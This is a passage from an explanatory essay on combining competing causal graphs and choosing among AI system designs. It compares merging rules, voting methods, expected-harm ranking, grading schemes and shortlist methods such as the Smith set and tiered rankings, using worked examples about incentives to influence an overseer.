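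The path problem remains. The order g₂, g₁, g₃ meets the condition, since only the first two graphs have D→P and only the last two have P→J. The merged graph is g₁, the only one with the harmful path. The problem goes away if each hypothesis adds arrows to the one before and removes none. All the graphs with a given incentive are then at the same end of the order, so the middle graph has the incentive exactly when most of the graphs do. Merging and voting therefore both give M, R, Q in the earlier example where influence spread from the overseer toward the public.

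With m variables, requiring each arrow to appear in more than (m − 1)/m of the graphs prevents loops in the merged graph. A loop has at most m arrows, and each would be missing from fewer than 1/m of the graphs, so at least one graph would have to contain the whole loop, which is impossible because every graph is acyclic. Below that threshold, some profile of graphs produces a loop.

This rule produces a sparse graph. The pension-fund example has six variables (D, P, W, F, J and L), so an arrow would need more than five sixths of the votes. With three hypotheses, it would need all three, and every scheme would look harmless. Bradley and colleagues leave open the problem of finding rules that are neither too permissive nor too restrictive about arrows.

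A priority rule puts the possible arrows to a vote in a fixed order, but rejects any arrow that would complete a loop with those already accepted. In the famine example, whichever of the three arrows comes last is rejected. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose which causal link to leave out.

A distance-based rule instead picks the loop-free graph that differs least from the experts' graphs, counting one difference for each arrow that one graph has and the other lacks. In the famine example, the three experts' graphs tie with four differences each. Kemeny's rule gives the same kind of three-way tie for the schemes in the running example. On the pension-fund graphs, the distance-based rule picks the majority graph, which has six differences, compared with eight for each of the three hypotheses.

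### Merging only the graphs that fit together

All the rules above are meant to produce a compromise between experts who contradict each other. In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020) merge models only when the experts don't contradict each other. The models include equations as well as arrows, and different experts may use different variables.

For each variable that two models share, Alrajeh and colleagues check whether one model gives the same account of the variable's causes as the other, possibly in more detail. For example, one expert might draw an arrow from the markets to the overseer's preferences, while another draws an arrow from the markets to the news and another from the news to the preferences. If the equations also agree, the second model is the more detailed one, because it includes the step through which the markets affect the preferences.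 Two models are compatible if, for each shared variable, one of them is at least as detailed as the other in this sense. Which one that is can differ between variables. The merged model takes each variable's equation from the more detailed account.

Alrajeh and colleagues proved that the merged model never has a loop. They also proved that, for any two variables in an expert's model, the merged model has a path from one to the other exactly when the expert's model does. Merging therefore can't create or delete paths between variables that an expert has already considered, which is how arrow-by-arrow voting went wrong in the examples.

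They say that their method satisfies all of Bradley and colleagues' conditions except the part of unbiasedness that requires treating the presence and absence of an arrow alike, which they consider unreasonable. This seems to overstate what the method satisfies, because it gives no merged model when the experts contradict each other, and universal domain was supposed to cover those cases. Two graphs with the same variables are compatible only if they have the same arrows. No two of the pension-fund hypotheses could be merged, and neither could any two of g₁, g₂ and g₃.

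Models that conflict can still be merged in part if they are split up first. Alrajeh and colleagues discuss two models of how prisoners become radicalized, one based on a prison in Pennsylvania and the other on the Texas prison system. The models share three main factors but differ on what causes one of them, the level of order in the prison. A policymaker can still merge other parts, such as those about contact with radical communities outside. A developer could similarly merge the parts that are the same across the hypotheses and keep the disputed parts about F, J and L separate.

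When conflicts remain, Alrajeh and colleagues assign probabilities. Let pᵢ be the policymaker's confidence that expert i is right. If the experts' chances of being right are independent, the probability that exactly the experts in group I are right is

p_I = Π_{i in I} pᵢ × Π_{j not in I} (1 − pⱼ).

The policymaker drops every group whose models conflict and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. In one version of the famine example, the confidences are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the second and third experts' models are compatible. The probability is then 14% that only the first expert is right, 32% that only the second is, 21% that only the third is, and 32% that the second and third both are.

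The independence assumption brings back the problem of near copies. Suppose the policymaker has 50% confidence in each of two experts who contradict each other, so their models get equal probabilities. If a third expert copies the first one's model, and the policymaker has 50% confidence in that expert too, the model's probability rises to 75%, although the copy adds no new evidence.

When the hypotheses all conflict, as h₁, h₂ and h₃ do, the method returns the same list with a probability for each. The developer still has to decide how to combine the hypotheses' implications for the schemes.

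### Why is the arrow missing?

A missing arrow can mean that an expert looked for an effect and found none, or didn't look for one. Friedenberg and Halpern (2018), in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, capture this distinction by having each model record, for every variable, which possible causes the expert considered.

Their example is a chemical reaction. One scientist finds that temperature affects the reaction itself. Another finds that temperature affects how one of the ingredients forms. Neither has considered the effect the other found. Under Alrajeh and colleagues' method, the models conflict because each lacks an arrow that the other has. Friedenberg and Halpern accept both arrows. They prefer one expert's account of a variable if that expert considered every cause the other did and can reproduce the other's findings under some background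 conditions.

Whether to merge g₁, g₂ and g₃ depends on why g₂ and g₃ are missing arrows. Suppose g₂ comes from people who study how forecasts influence overseers and never asked how overseers give approval, while g₃ comes from people who study approval and never asked about forecasts. Then each group has found half of the harmful path and neither has found M to be safe, so the merged graph should include the whole path. If both groups instead looked for the missing arrows and rejected them, the merged path contradicts what most of the experts concluded.

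Merging two models can produce a loop, for example if one has the arrows A→B and C→D and the other has B→C and D→A. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest putting all the arrows from both models into one graph and checking it for loops. If it has none, the merged model won't have any either. They also worry about explanations that fit an expert's findings only by assuming different background conditions for each finding, so they suggest giving less weight to merged models that need many such assumptions, with the decision-maker choosing how much less.

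### Why graphs are easier to merge than rankings

A ranking is also a graph, with an arrow from each option to every option below it. In *Graph Aggregation*, Endriss and Grandi (2016) treat voting on rankings as one case of combining graphs, alongside combining social networks and diagrams of which arguments attack which. They don't discuss causal graphs, but their framework covers any graphs with arrows between the same nodes. They ask which properties shared by all the original graphs carry over to the merged graph. A shared property is lost when majority voting ranks schemes in a cycle, or when a merged causal graph contains a loop.

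Endriss and Grandi consider rules that decide each arrow separately, keep every arrow that all the graphs have, and add none that all the graphs lack. With at least three nodes, any such rule that always preserves transitivity must be an oligarchy, in which an arrow appears exactly when every graph in some fixed group has it. If the rule must also give an arrow between every two nodes, it is a dictatorship, and this result is Arrow's theorem. Endriss and Grandi prove the same for many other properties that let some arrows force the inclusion of others or require a graph to include at least one arrow from a certain pair.

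Endriss and Grandi's impossibility theorems don't apply to the requirement that a graph have no loops, because that requirement only ever forbids arrows. A rule that keeps only the arrows that appear in every graph treats all the graphs alike, decides each arrow separately and never creates a loop. It avoids Bradley and colleagues' theorem because it treats an arrow's presence and absence differently. This is easy to accept for safety, since wrongly including an arrow and wrongly leaving one out have different consequences. But the developer then has to choose how many votes an arrow needs, and in the running example that choice determined whether every scheme looked dangerous or harmless.

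Similar reasoning applies to paths. Merging can't create a path that all the original graphs lack if the merged graph always fits inside one of them, as it does when only unanimous arrows are kept. Merging can't delete a path that they all have if the merged graph always contains one of them, as it does when every proposed arrow is kept. A rule that returns one of the original graphs gives both guarantees. Endriss and Grandi suggest, for example, returning the graph closest to the majority's. In the running example, though, all three hypotheses are equally close to the majority's graph, so the developer still has the same three ballots.

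### When merging is better than voting

Merging makes most sense when the graphs cover different parts of the world, or the same part in different detail. Ranking the schemes separately under each graph can then be dangerous, because a scheme may look safe to every team when each knows only part of a path to harm. A developer who asks specialists in markets, overseers and reviewers for their graphs should merge them before anyone ranks the schemes.

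Merging is harder to justify when the graphs are rival accounts of the same thing. The arrows in a hypothesis may depend on each other, so a combination can be implausible even when each arrow has a majority. Suppose D→P and P→J each have a probability of two thirds. If they are independent, the path from D to J has a probability of 4/9, or about 44%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from one third to two thirds. A merged graph shows the path as present, whereas keeping the hypotheses separate preserves the information about which arrows occur together.

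A developer can also merge the compatible parts, vote on what remains, and check whether merging everything would change the result. If it would, the disagreement between the two methods may show what to investigate. In the opening example, the methods would agree once an experiment settled whether the forecasts influence the overseer's preferences. If they do, g₃ gains the arrow D→P, two of the three graphs contain the harmful path, and Q wins under both methods. If they don't, none of the graphs contains that path and M wins under both.

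## Are the graphs voters or possible states of the world?

Unlike voters, causal hypotheses have no interests for a developer to balance. They are competing accounts of one world, and at most one of them is true. If h₁ is true, R is the safest scheme in the pension-fund example, and h₂ and h₃ are wrong about it. They matter only because one of them might be true instead.

This makes the hypotheses less like voters and more like what decision theorists call states of the world, the ways things might be for all the chooser knows. The usual advice is to consider how likely each state is and how well each option would do in it.

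That advice can differ sharply from a vote. MacAskill and colleagues retell a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a patient is equally likely to have condition A or condition C, and the doctor can't find out which. Drug A cures condition A but kills anyone with condition C, and drug C does the reverse. Drug B almost completely cures both conditions, so the doctor should surely give that one.

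Now suppose the two conditions vote. Condition A ranks the drugs A, B, C, and condition C ranks them C, B, A. Every pair ties, and all three drugs tie under the Borda count. If the probability of condition A rises to 51%, weighted majority voting and the weighted Borda count both pick drug A, which has a 49% chance of killing the patient. The ballots leave out the most important fact, that second place is almost as good as first while last place is fatal.

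### Could a majority of graphs be evidence?

Majority voting can also be defended on grounds of accuracy rather than fairness. Condorcet proved that a majority of jurors can be much more reliable than any one of them. Suppose each juror has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, independently of the others. A majority of three jurors is right 65% of the time, a majority of five 68%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If graphs were like these jurors, a large majority for R over M would be strong evidence that R is safer.

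A graph is one of the possible verdicts, not a juror who looks at evidence and reaches one. Adding a graph to the list gives people another possibility they should consider, but it doesn't add an observation.

The theorem's assumptions also fail. In the five-hypothesis profile, the three hypotheses that favor R all assume that reviewers follow a fixed checklist. If there is no checklist, none of the three gives a reason to favor R, so together they are no more reliable than one of them. Several rival graphs also can't each have a better than even chance of being true, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. A false graph may still rank two schemes correctly, but there is no general reason to expect this more than half the time.

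The research teams that propose the graphs are better candidates for jurors than the graphs themselves. Suppose three teams independently investigate whether R is safer than M. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If two teams favor R and one favors M, the probability that R is safer is 60%. If all three favor R, it is 77%. The teams' votes can therefore help a developer estimate the probability that R is safer, but not how much harm would follow if the majority were wrong.

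### Comparing expected harm

The alternative to voting is to give each hypothesis h a probability p_h and estimate H(s, h), the harm that scheme s would do if h were true. The expected harm of the scheme is

E(s) = Σ p_h × H(s, h), summed over all the hypotheses,

and the scheme with the lowest expected harm ranks first.

Suppose h₁ has a probability of 0.6 and h₂ has 0.4. As before, h₁'s ballot is R, M, Q and h₂'s is M, Q, R. These ballots could fit a set of harms in which R could be very harmful, or one in which M could be.

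| Scheme | Risky R: harm under h₁ | Under h₂ | Expected | Risky M: harm under h₁ | Under h₂ | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| M | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 12 | 1 | 7.6 |

In the risky-R case, M is the best choice and R is the worst. In the risky-M case, R is the best by a wide margin. The ballots and probabilities are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only those must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one. Weighted majority voting picks R both times, while the weighted Borda count picks M both times, with 1.4 points to R's 1.2.

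A developer choosing between R and M needs only two differences from the table: a, how much more harm M does than R under h₁, and b, how much more harm R does than M under h₂. R has the lower expected harm if 0.6a > 0.4b, that is, if a is more than two-thirds of b. In the risky-R case, a is 1 and b is 10. In the risky-M case, a is 10 and b is 2.

Ranking by expected harm also avoids several of the problems with voting. It can't produce a cycle, because it gives each scheme a single number and sorts by it. The order of R and M depends only on their own harms, so adding worse versions of M to the list can't help M. Near copies of a hypothesis don't matter either, as long as they and the original split its probability between them.

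The method needs probabilities. Without them, a developer could choose the scheme with the least bad worst case or the smallest maximum regret, but both rules require the sizes of the harms, not just the ballots.

### Why comparable harms avoid Arrow's impossibility

Arrow's theorem assumes that rankings are the only input. In 1970 Amartya Sen asked what would change if voters instead gave each option a number. Okasha explains that Arrow's conditions carry over easily. Independence, for example, now requires the overall order of two options to depend only on the numbers those two receive. But the impossibility follows only if we also assume that each voter's numbers contain no information beyond that voter's ranking of the options.

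We can relax that assumption in two ways, by counting the sizes of the gaps between a voter's numbers or by comparing one voter's numbers with another's. Sen showed that counting the gaps doesn't help unless we can also compare numbers between voters.

The two sets of harms in the table show why. Suppose the harms under h₁ are in one unit and the harms under h₂ are in another, and nobody knows how to convert between them. The units are then arbitrary, so multiplying all the harms under h₁ by 10 and dividing all those under h₂ by 5 should make no difference to the ranking. This rescaling turns the harms of R and M in the risky-R case into their harms in the risky-M case. By independence, the order of R and M doesn't depend on any other scheme's harms, so a rule has to rank R and M the same way in both cases.

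The same can be done with any two schemes. If the units are arbitrary, a hypothesis's numbers for two schemes show only which is more harmful. A rule that satisfies independence can therefore use only the rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies again. With a common unit, nobody can rescale the harms under one hypothesis alone, so a rule can treat the two cases differently.

Okasha mentions an exception in which some rules satisfy Arrow's conditions even without a common unit, provided the numbers have a natural zero and are never negative. One such rule would rank each scheme by the product of its harms under the different hypotheses. Changing the unit under one hypothesis multiplies every product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. This rule wouldn't help in the pension-fund example, because each scheme is harmless under one of the three hypotheses and all the products would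 be zero.

In Okasha's own application, scientists choose between theories. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, rank theories by multiplying each theory's probability before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the theory were true. If those two probabilities are the voters, this rule satisfies weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship. It doesn't satisfy universal domain, because probabilities can't be greater than 1. But Okasha proved that the other conditions would still conflict under this restriction if the rule could use only the two rankings, so the restriction doesn't explain how the rule avoids the conflict.

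He also warns that scientists who escape Arrow's problem may end up with Kuhn's, because many rules satisfy the conditions once the numbers are comparable. A developer has a similar choice of rules. Minimizing the expected square of the harm, for instance, would give extra weight to disasters. But the developer can at least use probabilities to decide how much each hypothesis should count, while scientists have nothing similar for weighing simplicity against accuracy.

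Stegenga (2015) argues in *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Okasha versus Sen* that this escape is rarely available in science. Statisticians can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters, but biologists in the 1940s couldn't do that when they debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA. Even when there are numbers, the scale may be a convention. Statisticians often measure a theory's inaccuracy by squaring its errors and adding them up, but they could use fourth powers instead. A theory with one error of 3 is less inaccurate than a theory with three errors of 2 when errors are squared (9 versus 12), but more inaccurate when they are raised to the fourth power (81 versus 48).

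Some criteria may also supply numbers while others supply only rankings. The obvious way to make them comparable is to convert the numbers to rankings, which brings Arrow's problem back. Stegenga also asks how the Bayesian rule relates to criteria such as simplicity and scope. If scientists use those criteria to work out the probabilities, they need a rule for combining them, and Arrow's theorem applies to that rule too.

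### Do causal graphs supply comparable harms?

Comparing the stakes is a serious problem when the voters are moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues consider whether to kill one person to save fifty. Utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being, conflicts with a theory based on rights, and there is no intuitive answer to which has more at stake. Some theories may not even have magnitudes of their own. On their reading of Kant's ethics, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it doesn't make sense to ask which gap is larger.

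Causal hypotheses don't have to differ in this way, because their differences are about what affects what, not about what matters. Suppose R would cost pensioners $10 million if h₂ is true, and M would cost them $1 million if h₁ is true. We can tell that the first loss is ten times the second without knowing which hypothesis is true. If money is too narrow a measure, a panel could rate every outcome on one scale from 0 to 100 and use that scale for every graph.

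A causal graph alone contains no magnitudes, which is also the problem with weighting incentives. To measure the harm from a path through the overseer's preferences, someone has to estimate how strong the incentive is, how likely the system is to act on it, and how much damage would follow. If manipulation would cost $5 million and has a 20% chance of happening, the expected loss is $1 million. If the chance could be anything from 2% to 50%, the expected loss ranges from $100,000 to $2.5 million.

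An estimate that rough may still be enough to choose between M and R. In the risky-R case, with harms in millions of dollars, R would be the better choice only if M did at least $6.7 million more harm than R under h₁. The whole estimated range is below that threshold, so M is better. If R's extra harm under h₂ were $2 million instead of $10 million, the threshold would be about $1.3 million, which is inside the range, and the estimate wouldn't be enough.

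People may also disagree about how bad the outcomes are, for example whether manipulating an overseer is worse than losing pensioners' money. A vote makes more sense there than among graphs, because the disagreement is about values and the people have interests of their own.

Often, only some of the hypotheses will come with numbers. One team may have measured how strongly forecasts influence overseers, while another has only drawn a diagram. Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* discusses the same problem for moral theories, some of which have magnitudes while others only rank the options. One solution is to add numbers, such as Borda scores, to the bare rankings, but infinitely many sets of numbers fit any ranking, so the choice looks arbitrary. Another is to reduce everything to rankings, which loses information. Tarsney tentatively defends a third as the least bad, which is to combine theories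 of the same kind first and then combine the results.

A developer could follow that advice by ranking the schemes by expected harm under the measured hypotheses, then counting that ranking as a ballot alongside those of the other hypotheses. But adding numbers is easier to defend for graphs than for moral theories. If a moral theory only ranks the options, there are no hidden magnitudes to discover. A scheme, however, would do some definite amount of harm if a hypothesis were true, whether or not anyone has measured it. An expert can estimate that amount, and later evidence can correct the estimate. This also answers part of Stegenga's criticism, since he doubts that criteria such as fruitfulness have magnitudes.

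### Grades as a middle course

Grades contain more information than rankings but are easier to give than estimates of harm. In *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, Gaertner and Wüthrich (2015) suggest that a scientist judge each theory on each criterion with a shared set of verdicts, such as "very high", "satisfactory" and "insufficient". Each verdict has a score, and the theory with the highest total wins. The rule satisfies Arrow's conditions once they are restated for scores. But a verdict has to mean the same thing for every criterion, so "insufficient" simplicity must count as much as "insufficient" accuracy.

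The result can depend on how many grades there are. Gaertner and Wüthrich imagine two scientists, Anna and Peter, who agree that the first of two theories is better on one criterion and the second is better on two others. Anna uses three grades and gives the first theory 3, 1 and 1, and the second 1, 2 and 2, so they tie at 5. Peter uses two grades and gives the first theory 2, 1 and 1, and the second 1, 2 and 2, so the second wins 5 to 4.

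Boyer-Kassem objects to adding up scores because the numbers are arbitrary if the grades only have an order, and because one mistaken grade always affects the total. He recommends Majority Judgment, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed for elections and wine competitions. It ranks the options by their median grade and breaks ties by looking at the grades on either side of the median.

Adapting Balinski and Laraki's theorems, he shows that infinitely many rules for combining grades, including adding up scores, satisfy eight conditions that resemble Arrow's. He then considers a ninth condition, which limits the effect of mistakes. Suppose the overall ranking puts theory A above theory B, but one criterion grades B above A. Exaggerating that criterion's grades in B's favor shouldn't raise B's overall standing or lower A's. No rule satisfies this condition for every pair of theories.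 But Majority Judgment is the only rule that satisfies the first eight and also satisfies the ninth for "polarized" pairs, in which the higher a criterion grades one theory, the lower it grades the other.

Applied to the five-hypothesis profile, adding up and taking the median choose different schemes. Let each scheme's grade be its number of harmful incentives, so that lower is better:

| Scheme | Three hypotheses like h₁ | Two hypotheses like h₂ | Total | Median |
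|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 4 | 0 |
| M | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Q | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 8 | 2 |

M wins by total grade and R wins by median grade. The Borda count and majority voting disagree in the same way, but for a different reason. Removing Q changes the Borda winner but not the other schemes' grades.

The total depends on how bad two harmful incentives are compared with one. M does better than R only if a scheme with two harmful incentives is more than one and a half times as bad as a scheme with one. If we count incentives, we assume that two are twice as bad as one.

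The median avoids that assumption, but it ignores how bad the grades are under a minority of the hypotheses. If R had twenty harmful incentives under the last two hypotheses instead of two, its median grade would still be 0. Ignoring extreme grades makes sense when the grades are imperfect measurements of the same thing, because an extreme grade may be a mistake. But R's three good grades and two bad ones could all be correct, since each describes what would happen if a different hypothesis were true. If the five hypotheses are equally likely, there is a 40% chance that R has a bad grade under the true one. A developer who cares about expected harm should therefore prefer the total, with scores that reflect how bad each grade is.

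Medians are more useful for combining the opinions of several experts about the same graph. But taking medians twice, once across experts and once across graphs, can give different results depending on the order. Boyer-Kassem gives an example with scientists and criteria that works equally well with experts and graphs:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Median for the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
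| Graph 1 | Good | Good | Fair | Good |
| Graph 2 | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Graph 3 | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Median for the expert | Good | Good | Fair | |

The median of the experts' medians is Good, while the median of the graphs' medians is Fair. A developer could avoid this discrepancy by taking the median only across experts, to limit the effect of mistakes, and then averaging across the graphs, weighted by their probabilities. The averaging would require numerical scores for the grades.

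### Should the rule depend on the information?

MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count only for moral theories that merely rank the options, because they think the right rule depends on how much people know about the stakes. If the theories' units are comparable, people should maximize expected value, weighting each theory by its probability. If the theories have magnitudes but no common unit, people should first rescale them so that every theory's numbers have the same spread.

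A developer who can estimate the harms should therefore compare expected harms, and use voting among causal graphs only as a fallback when the ballots are the only information available. That seems right for a single decision, but Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that avoiding comparisons of stakes causes trouble when there are several decisions or when new evidence is expected.

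His example concerns moral theories, but it also works with causal hypotheses. A developer thinks that h₁ and h₂ are equally likely. An audit will soon favor one of them and raise its probability to 1/2 + ε, where ε is less than 1/4. The developer will then choose between a cautious scheme and a risky one, with these safety scores, where higher is better:

| | Cautious scheme | Risky scheme |
|---|---|---|
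| Audit favors h₁ | 4 under either hypothesis | 5 if h₁ is true, 1 if h₂ is true |
| Audit favors h₂ | 4 under either hypothesis | 5 if h₂ is true, 1 if h₁ is true |

Whatever the audit finds, the more probable hypothesis ranks the risky scheme first. With only two schemes, weighted majority voting and the Borda count both select that hypothesis's top-ranked scheme, so the developer always chooses the risky one.

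Now suppose that h₁ is true. The audit then favors h₁ with a probability of 1/2 + ε, so the expected score from following the vote is

5(1/2 + ε) + 1(1/2 − ε) = 3 + 4ε.

This is less than 4 because ε is less than 1/4. For example, if the audit raises the probability to 60%, the vote gives an expected score of 3.4, while always choosing the cautious scheme gives 4. The calculation is the same if h₂ is true, so the developer knows before the audit that following the vote is worse on average under both hypotheses.

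It may seem odd for the audit's result to change which risky scheme is on offer, so Gustafsson gives a longer example in which a separate chance event determines the scheme. In that example, following the vote has an expected score of 5 + 3ε, compared with 6 for always being cautious, so it does worse whenever ε is less than 1/3.

A developer might try to avoid the problem by voting on complete plans before the audit and then sticking to the winner. Gustafsson objects that this ignores the new evidence, and that nothing makes the starting point a better time to judge than later. His argument also applies to rules that rescale each theory's numbers separately for each decision. With two options, rescaling makes the gap between them the same size under both theories, so the option ranked higher by the more probable theory always wins.

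Maximizing expected value avoids the problem as long as the exchange rate between the theories' units stays the same, even if that rate is arbitrary. Gustafsson thinks it probably is arbitrary for moral theories, but that maximizing expected value might still be the best principle available. The case for it is stronger with causal hypotheses, because one measure of harm can apply to all of them, so the exchange rate isn't arbitrary.

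Using the same numbers throughout protects a developer only from choosing plans that are worse under every hypothesis. The numbers can still be wrong. If a developer in the risky-R case estimated R's harm under h₂ at 1 when it was really 10, they would calculate an expected harm of 0.4 for R and 0.6 for M. They would then choose R, whose true expected harm is 4.

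## What can be reported when no full ranking is defensible?

A developer without trustworthy estimates of harm may be left with conflicting ballots. A full ranking would then go beyond the evidence, but the ballots may still support a few comparisons or a shortlist.

### Comparisons that every graph supports

The most cautious report is the unanimity order, which puts one scheme above another only if at least one hypothesis ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. It is empty for the running example's cycle, because the three hypotheses don't all agree on any pair. In the five-hypothesis profile, it ranks only M above Q, so the developer can rule out Q but can't choose between R and M.

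The unanimity order doesn't depend on the probabilities of the hypotheses. If M does less harm than Q under every hypothesis, M has the lower expected harm however people divide the probability among them. If Q does less harm under even one hypothesis, giving that hypothesis enough probability could reverse the result. Adding near copies of a hypothesis doesn't change the order either, since repeating a ballot can't create or remove agreement.

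New evidence can quickly add comparisons. In the earlier example, an audit cleared R of harmful incentives, so R now ties with or beats each rival under every hypothesis. The unanimity order, which was empty before the audit, now ranks R above both rivals.

People who can estimate the harms but not the probabilities may still be able to compare two schemes. In the risky-R case, M has a lower expected harm than R unless the probability of h₁ is above about 91%. People who disagree about that probability but all put it below 90% can still report that M is better than R.

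### Shortlists from majority votes

The Smith set is the smallest group of schemes in which every member beats every scheme outside the group by pairwise majority. In the five-hypothesis profile it contains only R. In the cycle it contains all three schemes, R, M and Q. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein point out in *Tournament Solutions* that any rule must select all three if it uses only the winner of each pairwise contest and treats the options alike. Each scheme in the cycle beats one rival and loses to the other, so such a rule has no basis for choosing among them.

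Suppose a fourth scheme, Z, has harmful incentives on P, W and a third variable under every hypothesis. Z loses to R, M and Q, so it is outside the Smith set. It would also be outside if only two of the three hypotheses ranked it last. The developer still can't choose among R, M and Q, but can stop considering Z.

The Smith set can also keep a scheme that is plainly worse than another. S, the slightly worse version of R from an earlier example, comes immediately below R on every ballot. But S beats M by two to one, so a group that contains M but not S can't be the Smith set. The Smith set therefore contains all four schemes.

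The uncovered set fixes this. Scheme X covers scheme Y if X beats Y, X beats everything Y beats, and everything that beats X also beats Y. The uncovered set contains every scheme that no other scheme covers. R covers S, because R beats S and both of them beat M and lose to Q, so the uncovered set is R, M and Q. According to Brandt and colleagues, it is the largest shortlist based only on majority results that never includes an option every voter ranks below the same alternative. Tarsney recommended it in 2019 as an alternative to the Borda count for people who are unsure which moral theory is right.

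However, removing an option that is already off the list can change the uncovered set. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, the majority results among five options are:

- a beats b, c and e.
- b beats c and d.
- c beats d and e.
- d beats a and e.
- e beats b.

Here a covers e, and the other four options are uncovered. If e is deleted, b covers c, because e was the only option that c beat and b didn't. The shortlist then shrinks to a, b and d. The Smith set doesn't have this problem, because deleting an option outside the set never changes which options are in it.

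Gordienko and colleagues recommend that AI benchmarks report the full majority ranking if there is one, and otherwise the model that beats every other. If no model does, they recommend reporting the Smith set along with the conflicting comparisons inside it, and letting users pick from the set according to their own priorities, such as accuracy.

They tried this on OpenML, the larger of the two collections of classifier tests described earlier. Of its 80 datasets, 40 gave a full ranking and another 21 gave a single winner. On 18 of the remaining 19, the Smith set left out at least one classifier.

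Identifying only the winner was also more robust than giving a full ranking. Gordienko and colleagues resampled the questions in the MMLU exam benchmark and recalculated the rankings by accuracy, speed and brevity. In cases that originally had a full majority ranking, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples on average, while the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%.

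A majority shortlist can still be too short. In the five-hypothesis profile, both the Smith set and the uncovered set contain only R, although two of the five rank R last. If the developer counts the three near copies of the checklist hypothesis as one, both sets contain only M. The result is worse in the earlier medical example, where condition A has a probability of 51% and both sets exclude drug B, the sensible choice, and contain only drug A, which may be fatal.

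### Tiers with a limit on dissent

A developer can also limit how many hypotheses any comparison may overrule. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) sorts options into tiers and compares only options in different tiers, so sharing a tier doesn't imply that two options are equally good. The user chooses a threshold τ, at least 0 and less than 1/2, and no comparison may contradict more than that share of the voters.

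The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw an arrow from A to B if more than a share τ of the voters rank A at least as high as B. This arrow means that B may not go above A.
2. Put two options in the same tier if a chain of arrows leads from each to the other.
3. Order the tiers by following the arrows that remain between them.

Kadekodi and colleagues prove that this always gives the tiered ranking with the most comparisons that the threshold allows, and that there is only one such ranking.

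In the running example's cycle, all three schemes share a tier at every threshold τ. Each majority is two to one, so if τ is less than 1/3, arrows run both ways between every pair. If τ is 1/3 or more, only the majority arrows remain, but they still form a cycle from R to M to Q and back to R.

In the five-hypothesis profile, arrows run both ways between R and each of its rivals until τ reaches 2/5. Below that threshold, a chain of arrows from Q through R to M puts M and Q in the same tier, which hides the fact that every hypothesis ranks M above Q. At 2/5, the result jumps to the full ranking R, M, Q.

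| Profile | Unanimity order | Smith set | Uncovered set | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | no comparisons | R, M, Q | R, M, Q | one tier |
| Cycle with Z | R, M and Q above Z | R, M, Q | R, M, Q | R, M and Q above Z |
| Cycle with S | R above S | R, M, Q, S | R, M, Q | one tier |
| Five hypotheses | M above Q | R | R | one tier if τ < 2/5, otherwise R, M, Q |

If the developer weights the hypotheses by probability and the true hypothesis is on the list, the threshold τ is the maximum probability that any one comparison is the wrong way around. If the five hypotheses are equally likely, a developer who reports R above M accepts a 40% chance that M is safer. The threshold doesn't reflect how bad that mistake would be.

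Kadekodi and colleagues also prove that if one option beats every other by majority, it is alone in the top tier once τ is high enough. The threshold at which this happens shows how contested the win is. They also prove that adding a new option may merge tiers but can't reverse a comparison or split a tier. Under the Borda count, adding an option can reverse a comparison, as the examples with worse versions of M showed.

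Another guarantee helps when set inclusion can't compare two schemes. If a voter's view of a pair is missing, the user enters it as a tie, and any comparison the method still makes would hold whatever the missing view turned out to be. Suppose the three hypotheses that favor R in the five-hypothesis profile can't compare M with Q. At a threshold of 2/5, the method puts R in the top tier and M and Q together below it. The developer can report this result without claiming that those hypotheses rank M and Q equally.

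Kadekodi and colleagues tested the method on five sets of real preferences, including preferences about law schools and sushi. With the highest threshold that never overruled a majority, four of the five sets had a single option in the top tier, but only the sushi data gave a full ranking. That ranking required a threshold of 0.48, so some of its comparisons overruled almost half of the 5,000 people.

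Dropping or reversing 10% of the individual preferences never reversed a comparison between tiers on any of the five datasets. Ordinary rankings were less stable. On the law school data, which had only five voters, dropping 10% of the preferences reversed an average of 29.5% of the comparisons under Kemeny's rule and 1.6% under the Borda count.

Much of this stability comes from making fewer comparisons. For 175 computer science departments, the method produced only three tiers and left 95.5% of the pairs uncompared. Plausible causal graphs that differ in many ways could give a similarly uninformative result.

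In a further experiment, Kadekodi and colleagues trained a program on five people's judgments to recognize toxic chatbot conversations, then compared its predictions with the judgments of 118 other people. The average error rate was 39.9% when they combined the five people's judgments into tiers, and 44.5% when they used a version of the Borda count. This is evidence that tiers can preserve useful information about disagreement, but the people judging toxicity differed partly in opinion, while causal hypotheses differ about facts.

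### A shortlist with something for each graph

A developer may be able to prototype two schemes and choose between them after an experiment. The shortlist should then include a good scheme for as many plausible hypotheses as possible, which is a different aim from finding the schemes with the most support.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, has a similar aim for AI models. It studies LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. LMArena gives each model a single quality score and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. LMArena's method puts a, b and c on top, which are the three models the minority likes least.

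Haghtalab and colleagues call a shortlist of k models stable unless more than 1/k of the users prefer a single model outside it to every model on it. The list a, b, c is unstable because 40% of the users prefer f to all three, and the limit is one third. A stable list could become unstable if a popular new model were entered.

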